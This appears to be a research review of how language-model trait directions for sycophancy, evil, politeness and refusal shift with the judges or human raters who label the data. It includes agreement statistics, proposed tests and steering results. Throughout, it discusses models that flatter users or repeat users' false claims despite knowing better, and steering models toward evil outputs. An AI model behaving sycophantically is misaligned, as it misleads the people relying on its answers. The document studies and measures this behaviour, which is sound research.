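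A judge has more influence on a trait direction when researchers pool several formats. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built a combined evil direction from all the texts that passed the filter. If each format supplied the same number of candidates, the pass rates of 72%, 28% and 14% would give descriptions about five times the weight of dialogues. The cosines between the formats' directions were 0.46, so if those directions had equal length, the combined direction would have a cosine of 0.95 with the description direction and 0.62 with the dialogue direction. If a second judge passed the same number of texts from each format, its combined direction would still have a cosine of about 0.95 with the first judge's.

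## What happens when the human raters change

A limited search found no study that builds trait directions in a language model from different people's labels and compares the directions. In research on trait directions, human raters mostly check a judge model's scores, and the direction comes from the judge's labels.

The closest precedent, *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022), learns concept activation vectors for film tags such as "funny". Two users may apply a tag to different films because they have different thresholds (a difference of degree) or because they mean different things by it (a difference of sense). The vectors are robust to differences of degree, but users with different senses of a tag would rank the films differently, so the study also learns personalised meanings. Differences of degree and sense correspond to raters' strictness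 and criteria, respectively, though the vectors describe films in a recommender system, not texts in a language model.

### People as a check on the judge

People agreed with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' judge on 91% of answer pairs, but that check left out answers near the filter's cutoff, where agreement is probably lower. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this concern. It counts a text as clear if two people gave it the same label and ambiguous if they didn't, then compares each of 13 language models with a third person. Agreement was much lower on the ambiguous texts. A fourth person would probably also agree less with the third on those texts, so the drop doesn't show that the models are worse judges than people.

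More informative checks use ordinary responses and also measure how well people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for nine kinds of harmful social behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings. Six people, working in pairs, labelled 90 responses. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6. Two people who labelled the same 30 responses differed in how well they agreed with the judge, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.43.

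In a second study, Huang and colleagues collected labels for 20 new responses per behaviour and compared them with those from three judges. Two of the behaviours, flattery (unsolicited praise) and deference (going along with a user who is wrong), are forms of sycophancy. The table lists kappas from both studies and from *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026), in which three people and the model o3 decided whether captions matched images.

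| What the labels are about | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful social behaviour, first study | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| Harmful social behaviour, second study | 0.73 | 0.44 to 0.65 |
| Flattery only | 0.76 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Deference only | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| Whether a caption matches an image | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.57 to 0.61 |

The gap is widest for flattery, where the judges agreed with each other far more than with people. Kappas between judges were 0.68 to 0.82, on a much larger set of responses. Directions built from the three judges' labels might therefore resemble one another but differ from a direction built from people's labels. If the judges are only stricter or more lenient than people, though, the directions could be the same. The human figures are rough because each comes from only 20 responses.

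People also influence the labels through the rubric. Huang and colleagues revised their rubric until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading of each behaviour, so the main judge's labels partly reflect the views of a few researchers.

Agreement between people also depends on the trait. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate how much replies to people seeking emotional support soothe, reframe and endorse. The experts' kappa was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64) for endorsing. Two judge models had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of the experts' ratings. According to the study, this doesn't make the models better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's peculiarities.

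Judge models may also vary less than people. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares nine language models with human raters on hate speech, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.82 among the models and 0.64 among people on whether a comment humiliates its target. In *StereoTales* (2026), where raters judged how harmful stereotypes are, ratings of the same item had an average standard deviation of 0.61 points among models and 1.00 among people. Model families differed mainly in overall harshness, which would change a direction little. The cosines of 0.93 to 0.99 between two judges' directions may therefore overstate how stable a direction would be with human raters.

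### Why people disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the causes of disagreement under the text, the task and the annotator. A short message may lack context, the instructions may leave a term undefined, and annotators may have different values or make mistakes. These causes can combine. For example, a vague definition of sycophancy lets raters' own views on politeness influence their ratings more.

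Much of the disagreement between raters is systematic, so many researchers now treat it as information. Researchers used to treat it as noise around one correct label and remove it by majority vote. Suppose half the raters count warmth as part of sycophancy, with the same weight as false agreement, and the other half ignore warmth. Under the earlier assumptions, their average ratings give a direction 18 degrees from the first group's and 27 degrees from the second's, so it represents neither group's idea of the trait.

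Some disagreement is noise. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four tasks. For yes-or-no labels with half the texts positive, this gives a kappa of 0.5 between one person's first and second attempts. If the inconsistencies are random slips, the person mislabels about 15% of the texts each time. Such random errors shorten the trait direction but don't rotate it.

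*JudgeProfile* (2026) provides some evidence of systematic disagreement. Seven people compared pairs of responses overall and on single attributes. On 21 pairs selected because people disagreed about them, agreement was 57.6% on the overall choice but 92.8% on the attributes. This suggests that people notice the same properties but weigh them differently, which would rotate a trait direction.

The study selected disputed pairs, though, which guaranteed low overall agreement. Averaging over attributes may also hide disagreement about the important ones. Language models in the study that chose different overall winners agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but on the correctness of the final answer only 66% of the time. Another limitation is that the task was to judge overall quality, which depends on more properties than sycophancy does.

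### Groups and individuals

Demographic groups label some texts differently. Xu and Jurgens report that raters' political and racial attitudes correlate with their toxicity judgements, including judgements of African American English, and that community insiders label gang-related language differently from academics. For less socially charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are, demographics don't consistently explain the differences. Even for offensiveness, raters' moral values mattered more than their geographic or cultural background. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) also cites a warning that demographics can't account for all the variation between individuals.

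In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models agree more with some groups of raters than others. They had three models label texts from four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, with three prompts each, and compared the results with individual people's labels. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group over another ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, so the models agreed almost equally with raters of different genders, races and education levels. The group they agreed with more also changed between datasets. For example, they tended to agree more with white raters on offensiveness but with non-white raters in one of the toxicity datasets.

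Disagreement among raters about a text predicted how well the models agreed with them far better than the raters' demographics did. This is partly automatic, because no label can match most raters when they are split. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data.

Their result leaves open whether the groups agree with each other. Suppose men and women disagree about the politeness of 40% of emails, and each group calls a different half of those polite. A model that sides with each group on half of the disputed emails agrees equally often with men and women, although directions computed from the two groups' ratings would differ. The study also reduced each demographic attribute to two categories, such as white and non-white, which could hide differences within each category.

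The group a rater belongs to can explain little of the variation between individuals and still shift a direction measurably. Suppose each rater scores sycophancy as false agreement plus a weight times warmth, and the weight varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average weight is 0 in one pool of 250 people and 0.2 in another, pool membership explains only about 4% of the variation in the weights. The table gives the typical angles if every person rates all the texts without mistakes.

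| Whose labels | Difference in the weight of warmth | Angle between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Two random pools of 250 people | 0.045 | 3° |
| The two pools described above | 0.2 | 11° |
| Two individuals, one of whom ignores warmth | 0.71 | 35° |

In this example, the pools differ by clearly more than chance, but individuals differ three times as much as the pools do. A study that compares only large groups could therefore find nearly identical directions even when individual raters have quite different ideas of sycophancy.

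### Models of individual raters

Some methods for predicting the labels that individual people give come close to building a direction for each person. Xu and Jurgens sort these methods into three families.

The oldest approach to modelling annotators assumes that each text has one true label and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong. Under this assumption, all annotators share one trait direction and differ only in their errors. A second approach uses one shared representation of the text but trains a separate output layer for each annotator. A third gives each annotator a vector, called an embedding, and predicts a label from that embedding and the text's representation. This works for thousands of annotators, even if each has labelled only a few texts.

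*AnnoBERT* (2022), a hate-speech model, uses annotator embeddings. The paper proposes testing them by checking whether annotators with a high kappa have similar embeddings. This resembles comparing kappas with the cosines between trait directions, but an annotator embedding describes how a person labels rather than where a language model represents a trait.

Separate output layers are a closer match. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained them on 35,108 tweets that 23 people had labelled for moral themes such as care and fairness. Each theme had three possible labels: virtue, vice or absent. The study compared two ways of adding annotators to the language model BERT. In the simpler version, annotator $j$'s scores for the three labels on text $i$ are

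$$l_{ij} = W h_i + b + B_j$$

Here $h_i$ is BERT's representation of the text, and $W$ and $b$ are the same for everyone. Only $B_j$ depends on the annotator, and it raises or lowers each label's score by a fixed amount. This version allows annotators to differ in strictness but not in criteria. The more flexible version gives every annotator separate weights:

$$l_{ij} = W_j z_i + b_j$$

Here $z_i$ is a shared list of 256 numbers computed from BERT's representation. The rows of $W_j$ act as annotator $j$'s own directions, since $W_j$ determines which features of the text matter to that annotator.

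Ren and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The average F1 was 62.6 when the model ignored who the annotator was, 66.8 with only the fixed adjustments and 72.8 with separate weights. Separate weights raised F1 most for purity, from 62.7 to 72.9. If people differed only in strictness, separate weights should have added little, so these results suggest that people also use different criteria.

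Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. The flexible version has about 17,700 annotator-specific numbers, compared with 69 in the simpler one. It also adds a shared layer, which may have improved the predictions by itself. The annotators labelled different tweets, and some pairs had no tweets in common, so their weights could differ partly because they saw different topics. A fairer test would fit separate weights only to tweets that every annotator being compared had labelled.

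Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets that keep individual ratings. The algorithms made larger errors for people who often disagreed with others, but people who had rated fewer texts were not significantly harder to predict. Raters who often disagree with others may make more mistakes, or they may apply consistent criteria that the algorithms fail to learn. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would give such a rater a different trait direction.

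### A test with two pools of raters

Existing data would allow a first test for politeness. Brown and colleagues describe a dataset called POPQUORN, in which 506 people, recruited to be roughly representative of the US population, rated 3,718 emails from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite). The pools could be the 236 men and the 267 raters who do not identify as men. The test would have six steps:

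1. Run every email through one open language model and store its average activation at a fixed layer.
2. Average each pool's ratings for each email, keeping only emails that both pools rated.
3. Let each pool mark the higher-rated half of the emails as polite and the rest as impolite. Both pools then have the same overall strictness.
4. Compute the difference of means for each pool and the cosine between the two directions.
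5. Reassign the raters at random to two pools of the same sizes and repeat steps 2 to 4. A thousand repetitions give the range of cosines to expect if gender makes no difference.
6. Scale the two original directions to equal length and steer the model with each. New raters from both groups then score the answers without knowing which direction produced them.

The random splits also account for shared noise, because rating the same emails raises the cosines between the split halves just as it raises the cosine between the original pools. A cosine of 0.95 between the original pools would be unremarkable if most random splits gave 0.93 to 0.97, but would be evidence of a difference if most gave 0.98 to 0.99.

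The test deliberately uses the raters' labels as classes, because changing the raters would probably make little difference if their labels were used only as a filter.

Difference of means is a better choice here than a linear probe because it is usually less noisy. In one comparison on English texts, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports a split-half cosine of 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for probe weights. The comparison used layers chosen to suit the difference of means, which probably widened the gap.

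For the steering step, 20 questions with five answers each would produce 100 answers per condition. With no steering, the two pools' directions and two directions from a random split, there would be 500 answers. Five raters from each group would then give 5,000 ratings in total. The possible outcomes are:

| Cosine between the pools' directions | Scores for the steered answers | Most likely meaning |
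|---|---|---|
| Within the range of the random splits | Both directions work equally well for both groups | Pool membership makes no detectable difference, although individuals may still differ |
| Below the range | Both directions work equally well for both groups | The pools' labels differ, but in ways that hardly affect the model's answers |
| Below the range | Each group gives higher scores to its own pool's direction | The pools have different ideas of politeness, and the choice of raters changes what the model does |
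| Below the range | Both groups give higher scores to the same direction | One pool's labels are noisier, or its criteria happen to produce a better direction for steering |
| Within the range | Each group gives higher scores to its own pool's direction | A small difference between the directions has a large effect, or the result is chance |

If even the random splits gave low cosines, the ratings would be too noisy to compare the groups. Researchers should also compute a direction from each half of a pool's raters, because careless ratings in one pool can lower the cosine between pools even when both have the same idea of politeness. Asking some raters to rate the same emails twice would show how often they contradict themselves.

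A test for sycophancy would need new ratings. For example, 100 people in each pool could each rate 100 of 1,000 answers, giving each answer ten ratings per pool. The answers should include borderline cases, as well as warm, truthful ones and cold, false ones to separate the effects of warmth and truthfulness on the ratings. The number of raters also matters because a panel of three can't reveal more than three dimensions of disagreement, as *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out.

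Researchers could also pool raters by how they rate, for instance by separating those who object to praise from those who don't. This would probably produce larger differences than grouping them by demographics. Researchers would have to sort the raters on one half of the answers and compare the directions on the other half, because using the same answers for both would make chance disagreements look like real differences between the pools.

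Comparing individuals takes many more labels per person. Suppose the trait separates the texts by 0.3 standard deviations in a typical dimension, and a rater mislabels 15% of the texts. Varshney's formula then gives an expected cosine of only 0.36 between two directions from the same person, each based on a different set of 50 texts. Reaching 0.9 would take about 800 texts per set if half are positive. The annotators in Ren and colleagues' data labelled about 5,000 tweets each on average, which may be enough to compare individuals' directions for moral themes, at least among annotators who labelled many of the same tweets.

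## Whether similar directions steer alike

The cosine between two judges' directions isn't enough to tell whether the directions steer a model similarly, because later layers respond more strongly to some components of a direction than to others.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. The sycophancy score rises by 2 points for each unit of the first number and by 10 for each unit of the third, and doesn't depend on the second. Adding judge A's direction, (1, 0, 0), raises the score by 2. Adding (1, 2, 0) also raises it by 2, although its cosine with A's direction is only 0.45. Adding (1, 0, 0.2), whose cosine with A's direction is 0.98, raises it by 4.

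A direction's length also affects how strongly it steers. If researchers scale all directions to the same length before steering, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do, (1, 2, 0) raises the score by only 0.9, because most of its length comes from the second number, which has no effect on the score.

### Additions that leave the outputs unchanged

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn the case of (1, 2, 0) into a general argument. Let $o$ be the model's logits and $J$ the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each number of the activation. For small pushes,

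$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

If $v_0$ is in the null space of $J$, then $J v_0 = 0$ and $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same logits as steering with $v$. The same is true of any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many directions have the same effect as $v$. Researchers who observe only the effects of steering can't tell which of these directions the model uses for the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore call steering vectors non-identifiable.

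The argument has three stated assumptions: the later layers respond smoothly to changes in the activation, the prompts vary enough for different levels of the trait to produce different activations, and steering can affect the outputs at all. It also requires the null space to contain a nonzero vector, which isn't guaranteed, because a model with about 50,000 logits and 4,096 numbers per activation could respond at least slightly to every direction. Because $J$ changes with the prompt, the same $v_0$ must also have no effect on the outputs for any prompt.

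Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the activations for 200 prompts. The activations varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and they treat the remaining directions as having no effect. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 90% of the dimensions in either model would show no variation, whether or not changes along them affect the later layers. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions without variation are also the ones that have no effect on the later layers.

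### Tests with random additions

Their main experiment covers five traits, including formality and politeness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1. They steered the model with the original and altered vectors on 100 test prompts, and classifiers scored the outputs for the trait. They report the difference in scores as Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two averages divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

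With ten random additions per trait, $d$ averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 100 independent outputs on each side, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.11, so the additions had little detectable effect on the trait scores. In a larger test with 50 additions per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three of the ten were above 0.2. In another test, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but $d$ is already divided by that variability.

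Venkatesh and Kurapath chose these additions at random rather than from the null space. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction matters for formality, so adding it should change formality very little. The additions still changed the outputs, even if the trait scores were nearly equal. When an addition had the same length as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's next-token logits 85 to 105% as far as the steering itself had, and Llama's 54 to 84% as far.

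They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two were between −0.54 and 0.32, and the trait scores differed by at most about $d = 0.25$. They consider sentiment in Llama the most striking case, with a cosine of −0.54 and a $d$ of 0.19. But a principal component has no natural sign, so the calculation could equally have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. If steering clearly raises sentiment, a vector and its opposite can't both produce that effect. The comparison has no unsteered baseline, so perhaps neither vector had much effect.

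The mathematical argument shows that similar steering effects don't prove that two raters found the same direction, but it doesn't follow that raters' directions at a wide angle to each other will steer alike. Their directions differ because their averages contain different texts. If one rater's positive texts are warmer, the difference between the directions includes warmth, which probably affects what the model writes. Adding a random component to a direction models small-sample noise better than it models disagreement about the trait.

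### Role vectors against a sycophancy vector

Two directions can produce equal trait scores even if every direction affects the logits. A score is a single number, and a small push of size $\alpha$ along $v$ changes it by $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the direction that raises the score fastest. Directions with the same component along $g$ therefore change the score equally, even if they are perpendicular to each other. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions with $g$ add up to at most 1, so two such directions can each have a cosine of about 0.71 with $g$, and eleven can each have a cosine of 0.3.

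Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects on sycophancy. They built a standard sycophancy vector from about 2,000 questions, each with one sycophantic and one honest answer. They compared it with vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic, from the library that Lu and colleagues released. Each role vector is the model's average activation while it plays the role, minus its average as the default assistant. Making these vectors required no texts labelled for sycophancy. Every role vector's cosine with the sycophancy vector was between −0.17 and 0.17.

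The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Kelkar and colleagues subtracted the log probability of the other answer from that of the answer matching the user's opinion, and called the difference the sycophancy logit. They also counted how often the model preferred the matching answer. All vectors had the same length, and within each model they applied the vectors in the table at the same strength.

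| Vector | Gemma 2 27B, change in logit | Gemma 2 27B, change in rate (points) | Qwen 3 32B, change in logit | Qwen 3 32B, change in rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate, added | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

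On average, the three role vectors reduced the logit 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. The Gemma result is better evidence, despite the lower figure, because random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen. The roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the average random vector's in Gemma, but only 1.0 to 1.7 in Qwen. The Qwen result also depends on the measure. The Judge vector had 86% of the sycophancy vector's effect on the logit but only about a fifth of its effect on the rate, so it made sycophantic answers less likely without changing many of the model's choices.

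The small overlap between the vectors can't easily explain these results. In Gemma, the three role vectors had cosines of zero or slightly above with the sycophancy vector, so any shared part would have made the model more sycophantic. In Qwen, the cosines were negative, but at most about 0.11 in size. If effects add up, the shared part would account for only about 0.2 of the 1.7 to 2.3 reduction. Kelkar and colleagues caution that a small component can have a large effect and that later layers may process both vectors similarly.

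In the same experiment, similar directions also had different effects. In Gemma, the Judge vector had a cosine of 0.65 with the Peacekeeper vector, higher than its cosine with Skeptic or Devil's Advocate. At the same strength, Judge lowered the logit by 0.56 and Peacekeeper by only 0.05. In Qwen-3.5 9B, Nguyen and colleagues found that vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other, but none changed how often the model mentioned the hints.

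Kelkar and colleagues tuned the steering strengths on sycophancy questions and chose the roles for their main comparison from a larger set. They found that two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma when added and in Qwen when subtracted. Their results therefore show that nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects, but not how often they do.

It might be more informative to compare the changes that vectors cause later in the model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares the average shifts in final-layer activations produced by vectors added at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The shifts from all layers except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The same calculation for two judges' directions would show how much of the angle between them remains by the time the model chooses a token.

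### Equal scores and different kinds of evil

A judge's score reduces a whole text to one number, so quite different texts can get similar scores. The three directions for evil that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found in OLMo-3-7B are an example. Each came from a different elicitation format, and the cosines between the directions were below 0.5. They steered the model with each direction in all three formats. The table gives the average gain in GPT-4.1-mini's evil score over the unsteered model and the average coherence of the steered texts.

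| Direction built from | Gain in descriptions | Gain in dialogues | Gain in stories | Average gain | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 12.8 | 56.0 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 70.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 71.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant except the dialogue direction's gain in stories (p = 0.064). If only the part that two directions share raised the evil score, a direction with a cosine of 0.47 to a format's own direction would have about 47% of that direction's effect. The measured figures are 64 to 136%, so the parts they don't share also make the texts more evil. In Apertus-8B, each format's own direction had the largest effect in that format, and the other two had 25 to 89% of that effect.

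The description and story directions had almost the same average gain in OLMo-3-7B, but the description direction produced much less coherent texts. The kinds of evil differed as well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the texts that scored above 50 into four types described by the psychologist Roy Baumeister:

- instrumental evil, where harm is a means to something else
- threatened egotism, where a person attacks others after a challenge to their self-image
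- idealism, where moral beliefs justify the harm
- sadism, where a person enjoys causing harm

Instrumental evil was the most common type for every direction. Threatened egotism was more common with the description direction, and idealism was more common with the dialogue direction. The dialogue direction hardly ever produced sadism. Every direction was tested on the same mix of test formats, so the test questions can't explain these differences. However, in Apertus-8B, sadism was more common with the dialogue direction, so the link between a direction's format and the type of evil it produces doesn't hold across models.

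The evidence for these types is also limited. In a comparison with human labels, GPT-4.1 identified all six sadistic texts but missed three of the seven idealistic ones. Only two texts showed threatened egotism. Even so, raters who associate evil with cruelty and raters who associate it with ruthless self-interest could obtain directions that have equal evil scores but make a model behave differently.

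Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built 11 directions from different kinds of requests that a model should decline, such as harmful requests and those with missing information. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportion. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification. At high strengths the model refused almost every request, which would hide differences between the directions, but the pattern was broadly similar at lower strengths.

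Whether different directions steer alike may depend on the type of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even combinations of five directions did not reliably capture all the ways steering can change the behaviour.

### The judge that grades the steering

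When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the experiment on the evil trait with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the order of the directions changed. They report GPT-4.1-mini's scores as gains over the unsteered model but DeepSeek's as raw scores, so the last column shows DeepSeek's scores minus 1.8, the average it gave the unsteered model.

| Direction built from | Gain under GPT-4.1-mini | Score under DeepSeek | DeepSeek score minus baseline |
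|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 12.8 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Dialogues | 9.9 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| Stories | 12.2 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| All three formats combined | 12.4 | 19.1 | 17.3 |

The dialogue direction had the smallest average gain under GPT-4.1-mini and the largest under DeepSeek. Moskvoretskii and colleagues see the same qualitative pattern with both judges, which is true in that every direction raised the evil score in every format. The ranking of the directions by average gain is less certain, because individual answers varied widely and came from only 20 test questions.

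Part of the change probably comes from how DeepSeek uses the scale. For dialogues steered with the dialogue direction, its scores averaged 47.8, with a standard deviation of 48.8. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 50, so DeepSeek must have given nearly every text a score close to 0 or 100. GPT-4.1-mini's scores varied much less, which suggests it gave more scores in the middle of the scale. A mildly evil text might get 40 from GPT-4.1-mini and either 0 or 100 from DeepSeek.

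The experiment changed the judge for filtering and grading at the same time, so the averages can't separate the two effects. The description direction was almost identical under both judges, but its gain in dialogues rose from 21.5 under GPT-4.1-mini to 31.8 under DeepSeek. That difference of about 10 points must come mostly from grading or chance. The dialogue direction's gain in dialogues rose by about 27 points. The two judges' dialogue directions were 22 degrees apart, so the change in direction may have contributed to the larger rise.

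To isolate the effect of grading, Robertson and colleagues gave three judges the same 88,000 answers from Gemma 3 27B. The answers covered 20 traits, each tested under 39 combinations of layer and steering strength and one unsteered, prompt-only condition. The judge Gemma 3 12B gave an average trait score of 59.2, compared with 47.7 from GPT-4.1-mini and 40.1 from Nova 2 Lite. The judges' average scores for each setting correlated at 0.82 to 0.94. Some of this agreement is expected, since any competent judge should see that strong steering produces more of a trait than weak steering.

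When each judge picked the setting with the best combination of trait expression and coherence, all three chose the same one for nine of the 20 traits. Two of the three agreed for seven traits, and each judge chose a different setting for the remaining four. Picking at random from 39 settings would almost never produce this much agreement. But for the 11 traits without full agreement, researchers using a different judge could have steered at another layer or strength, even though the direction at each layer stayed the same.

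Robertson and colleagues note that the best scores still correlated at 0.90 or higher between judges. This shows that the judges agree on which traits are easy to steer, but it doesn't show how much worse one judge would rate the setting that another prefers.

Grading errors can also grow with the steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) identifies refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and compares the results with an independent judge's on 160 texts. The two agreed on 78% of the texts overall, but on only 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at 20, with about 20 texts per strength. Heavily steered texts often degenerated into repetition that contained none of the phrases. A judge model that reads the whole text may do better than a phrase search, but it still needs checking at every strength being compared.

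### A test of equivalence

To show that two judges' directions steer alike, researchers can use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. It is not enough to find similar average scores or no significant difference, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

Researchers choose a margin $\delta$, such as 5 points on the trait score, before they see any results. They then steer with each direction and compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the average scores. The directions count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. With a margin of 5, an interval from −2 to 4 would pass, while one from −3 to 8 would be inconclusive even though it includes zero.

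The usual 20 test questions are too few for this margin. In the OLMo-3-7B experiment, the scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With ten independent answers per question, the difference between two directions on a single question would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The confidence interval from 20 questions would extend 4.6 points either side of the estimate, so the test would pass only if the measured difference were below 0.4 points. With 200 questions, the test would pass with a measured difference of up to 3.6 points.

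Researchers should scale the two vectors to the same length, because random labelling errors shorten a difference of means and would otherwise make one judge's direction look weaker. They should also apply the vectors at the same layer and at several strengths. Two directions may have equal effects at a high strength only because both have reached the top of the scale. If one direction needs twice the strength to produce the same scores throughout, it may contain an ineffective component like the one in (1, 2, 0), and testing at a single strength wouldn't reveal this.

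Two further comparisons would help interpret the result. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much any push changes the score, which mattered in Kelkar and colleagues' experiment with Qwen. Steering with directions built from two halves of one judge's texts would show how much the effect varies when the judge stays the same. If those two directions also fail the test, a failure between judges is only weak evidence that the judges differ.

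The test should include side effects, with a margin for each. Obvious candidates are coherence, related traits and, for a trait like evil, its different types. In Kuli's speech model, steering towards an emotion could produce the wrong one if the intended emotion's direction was barely distinguishable from those of other emotions. A test that scored only the intended emotion would miss this. For sycophancy, factual accuracy may matter. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen 16 true and false claims, and it answered correctly on all 16 with the Skeptic and Judge vectors. With the Devil's Advocate vector, which reduced the sycophancy logit the most of the three, it left three claims unresolved.

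Finally, every judge used to build a direction should also grade the texts steered with all the other directions. Suppose two judges give these invented average scores:

| Direction built with | Graded by judge A | Graded by judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A's labels | 30 | 42 |
| Judge B's labels | 28 | 46 |

If each judge grades only its own direction, B's direction appears to be 16 points stronger than A's. When both judges grade both directions, judge B's scores average 15 points higher than judge A's, but B's direction averages only 1 point stronger. Each judge scores its own direction higher, A by 2 points and B by 4. With an equivalence margin of 5 points and narrow enough confidence intervals, the directions would be equivalent under both judges.

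A limited search found no study of this test on trait directions from different judges. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' published results for OLMo-3-7B correspond to the cells with 30 and 46 in this table. If they kept the steered texts, they could fill in the other two cells by having each judge score the texts produced with the other judge's directions.

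## What agreement between judges says about a trait

Any two people can check whether an answer contains a number, but they may disagree about whether it is sycophantic. It would be useful to measure how well defined a trait is, and the cosine between different judges' directions looks like a natural candidate. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Judges who apply the same criterion get the same direction, apart from noise.
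2. Judges who apply different criteria get different directions.
3. A trait is well defined to the extent that competent judges apply the same criterion to it.
4. Therefore the cosine between judges' directions, corrected for noise, measures how well defined the trait is.

### The case for the argument

Any disagreement between judges lowers kappa, but under the earlier assumptions a trait direction changes only when judges have different ideas of the trait. Random errors and differences in strictness, which may have nothing to do with the trait's definition, therefore lower kappa without affecting the cosine between the judges' directions.

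But the cosine ignores strictness, so at best it measures ambiguity, not vagueness. A word is ambiguous if people mean different things by it, and vague if they mean the same thing but can't say where it starts to apply. "Tall" is the standard example of a vague word. Everyone agrees that it concerns height, so judges of tallness would get a cosine of 1 however much they disagreed about people of 1.80 metres. Measuring ambiguity may be enough for steering, which needs no cutoff, but not for a filter that drops every answer below 50.

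The argument also depends on the judges arriving at their criteria independently. If both judges follow the same detailed rubric, their agreement mainly shows that the rubric is clear. For example, they would agree perfectly if the rubric defined sycophancy as using at least three exclamation marks, even though that isn't what sycophancy means. To learn about the trait itself, researchers would have to give the judges only its name, or have a different person write each judge's rubric.

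### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Sycophancy is a good test because researchers have examined its parts inside language models. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours:

- sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim although it knows the right answer
- genuine agreement, where the model repeats a user's true claim
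- sycophantic praise, where the model flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true

No judge labelled the texts used to build the directions. The researchers wrote one dataset of simple arithmetic problems, such as 18 − 12, and adapted eight datasets of facts, such as which country a city is in. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the answer contained praise. To rule out ignorance as the reason for a wrong answer, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when the user expressed no opinion. The user was introduced as a professor, so calling them brilliant for a simple subtraction was clearly excessive.

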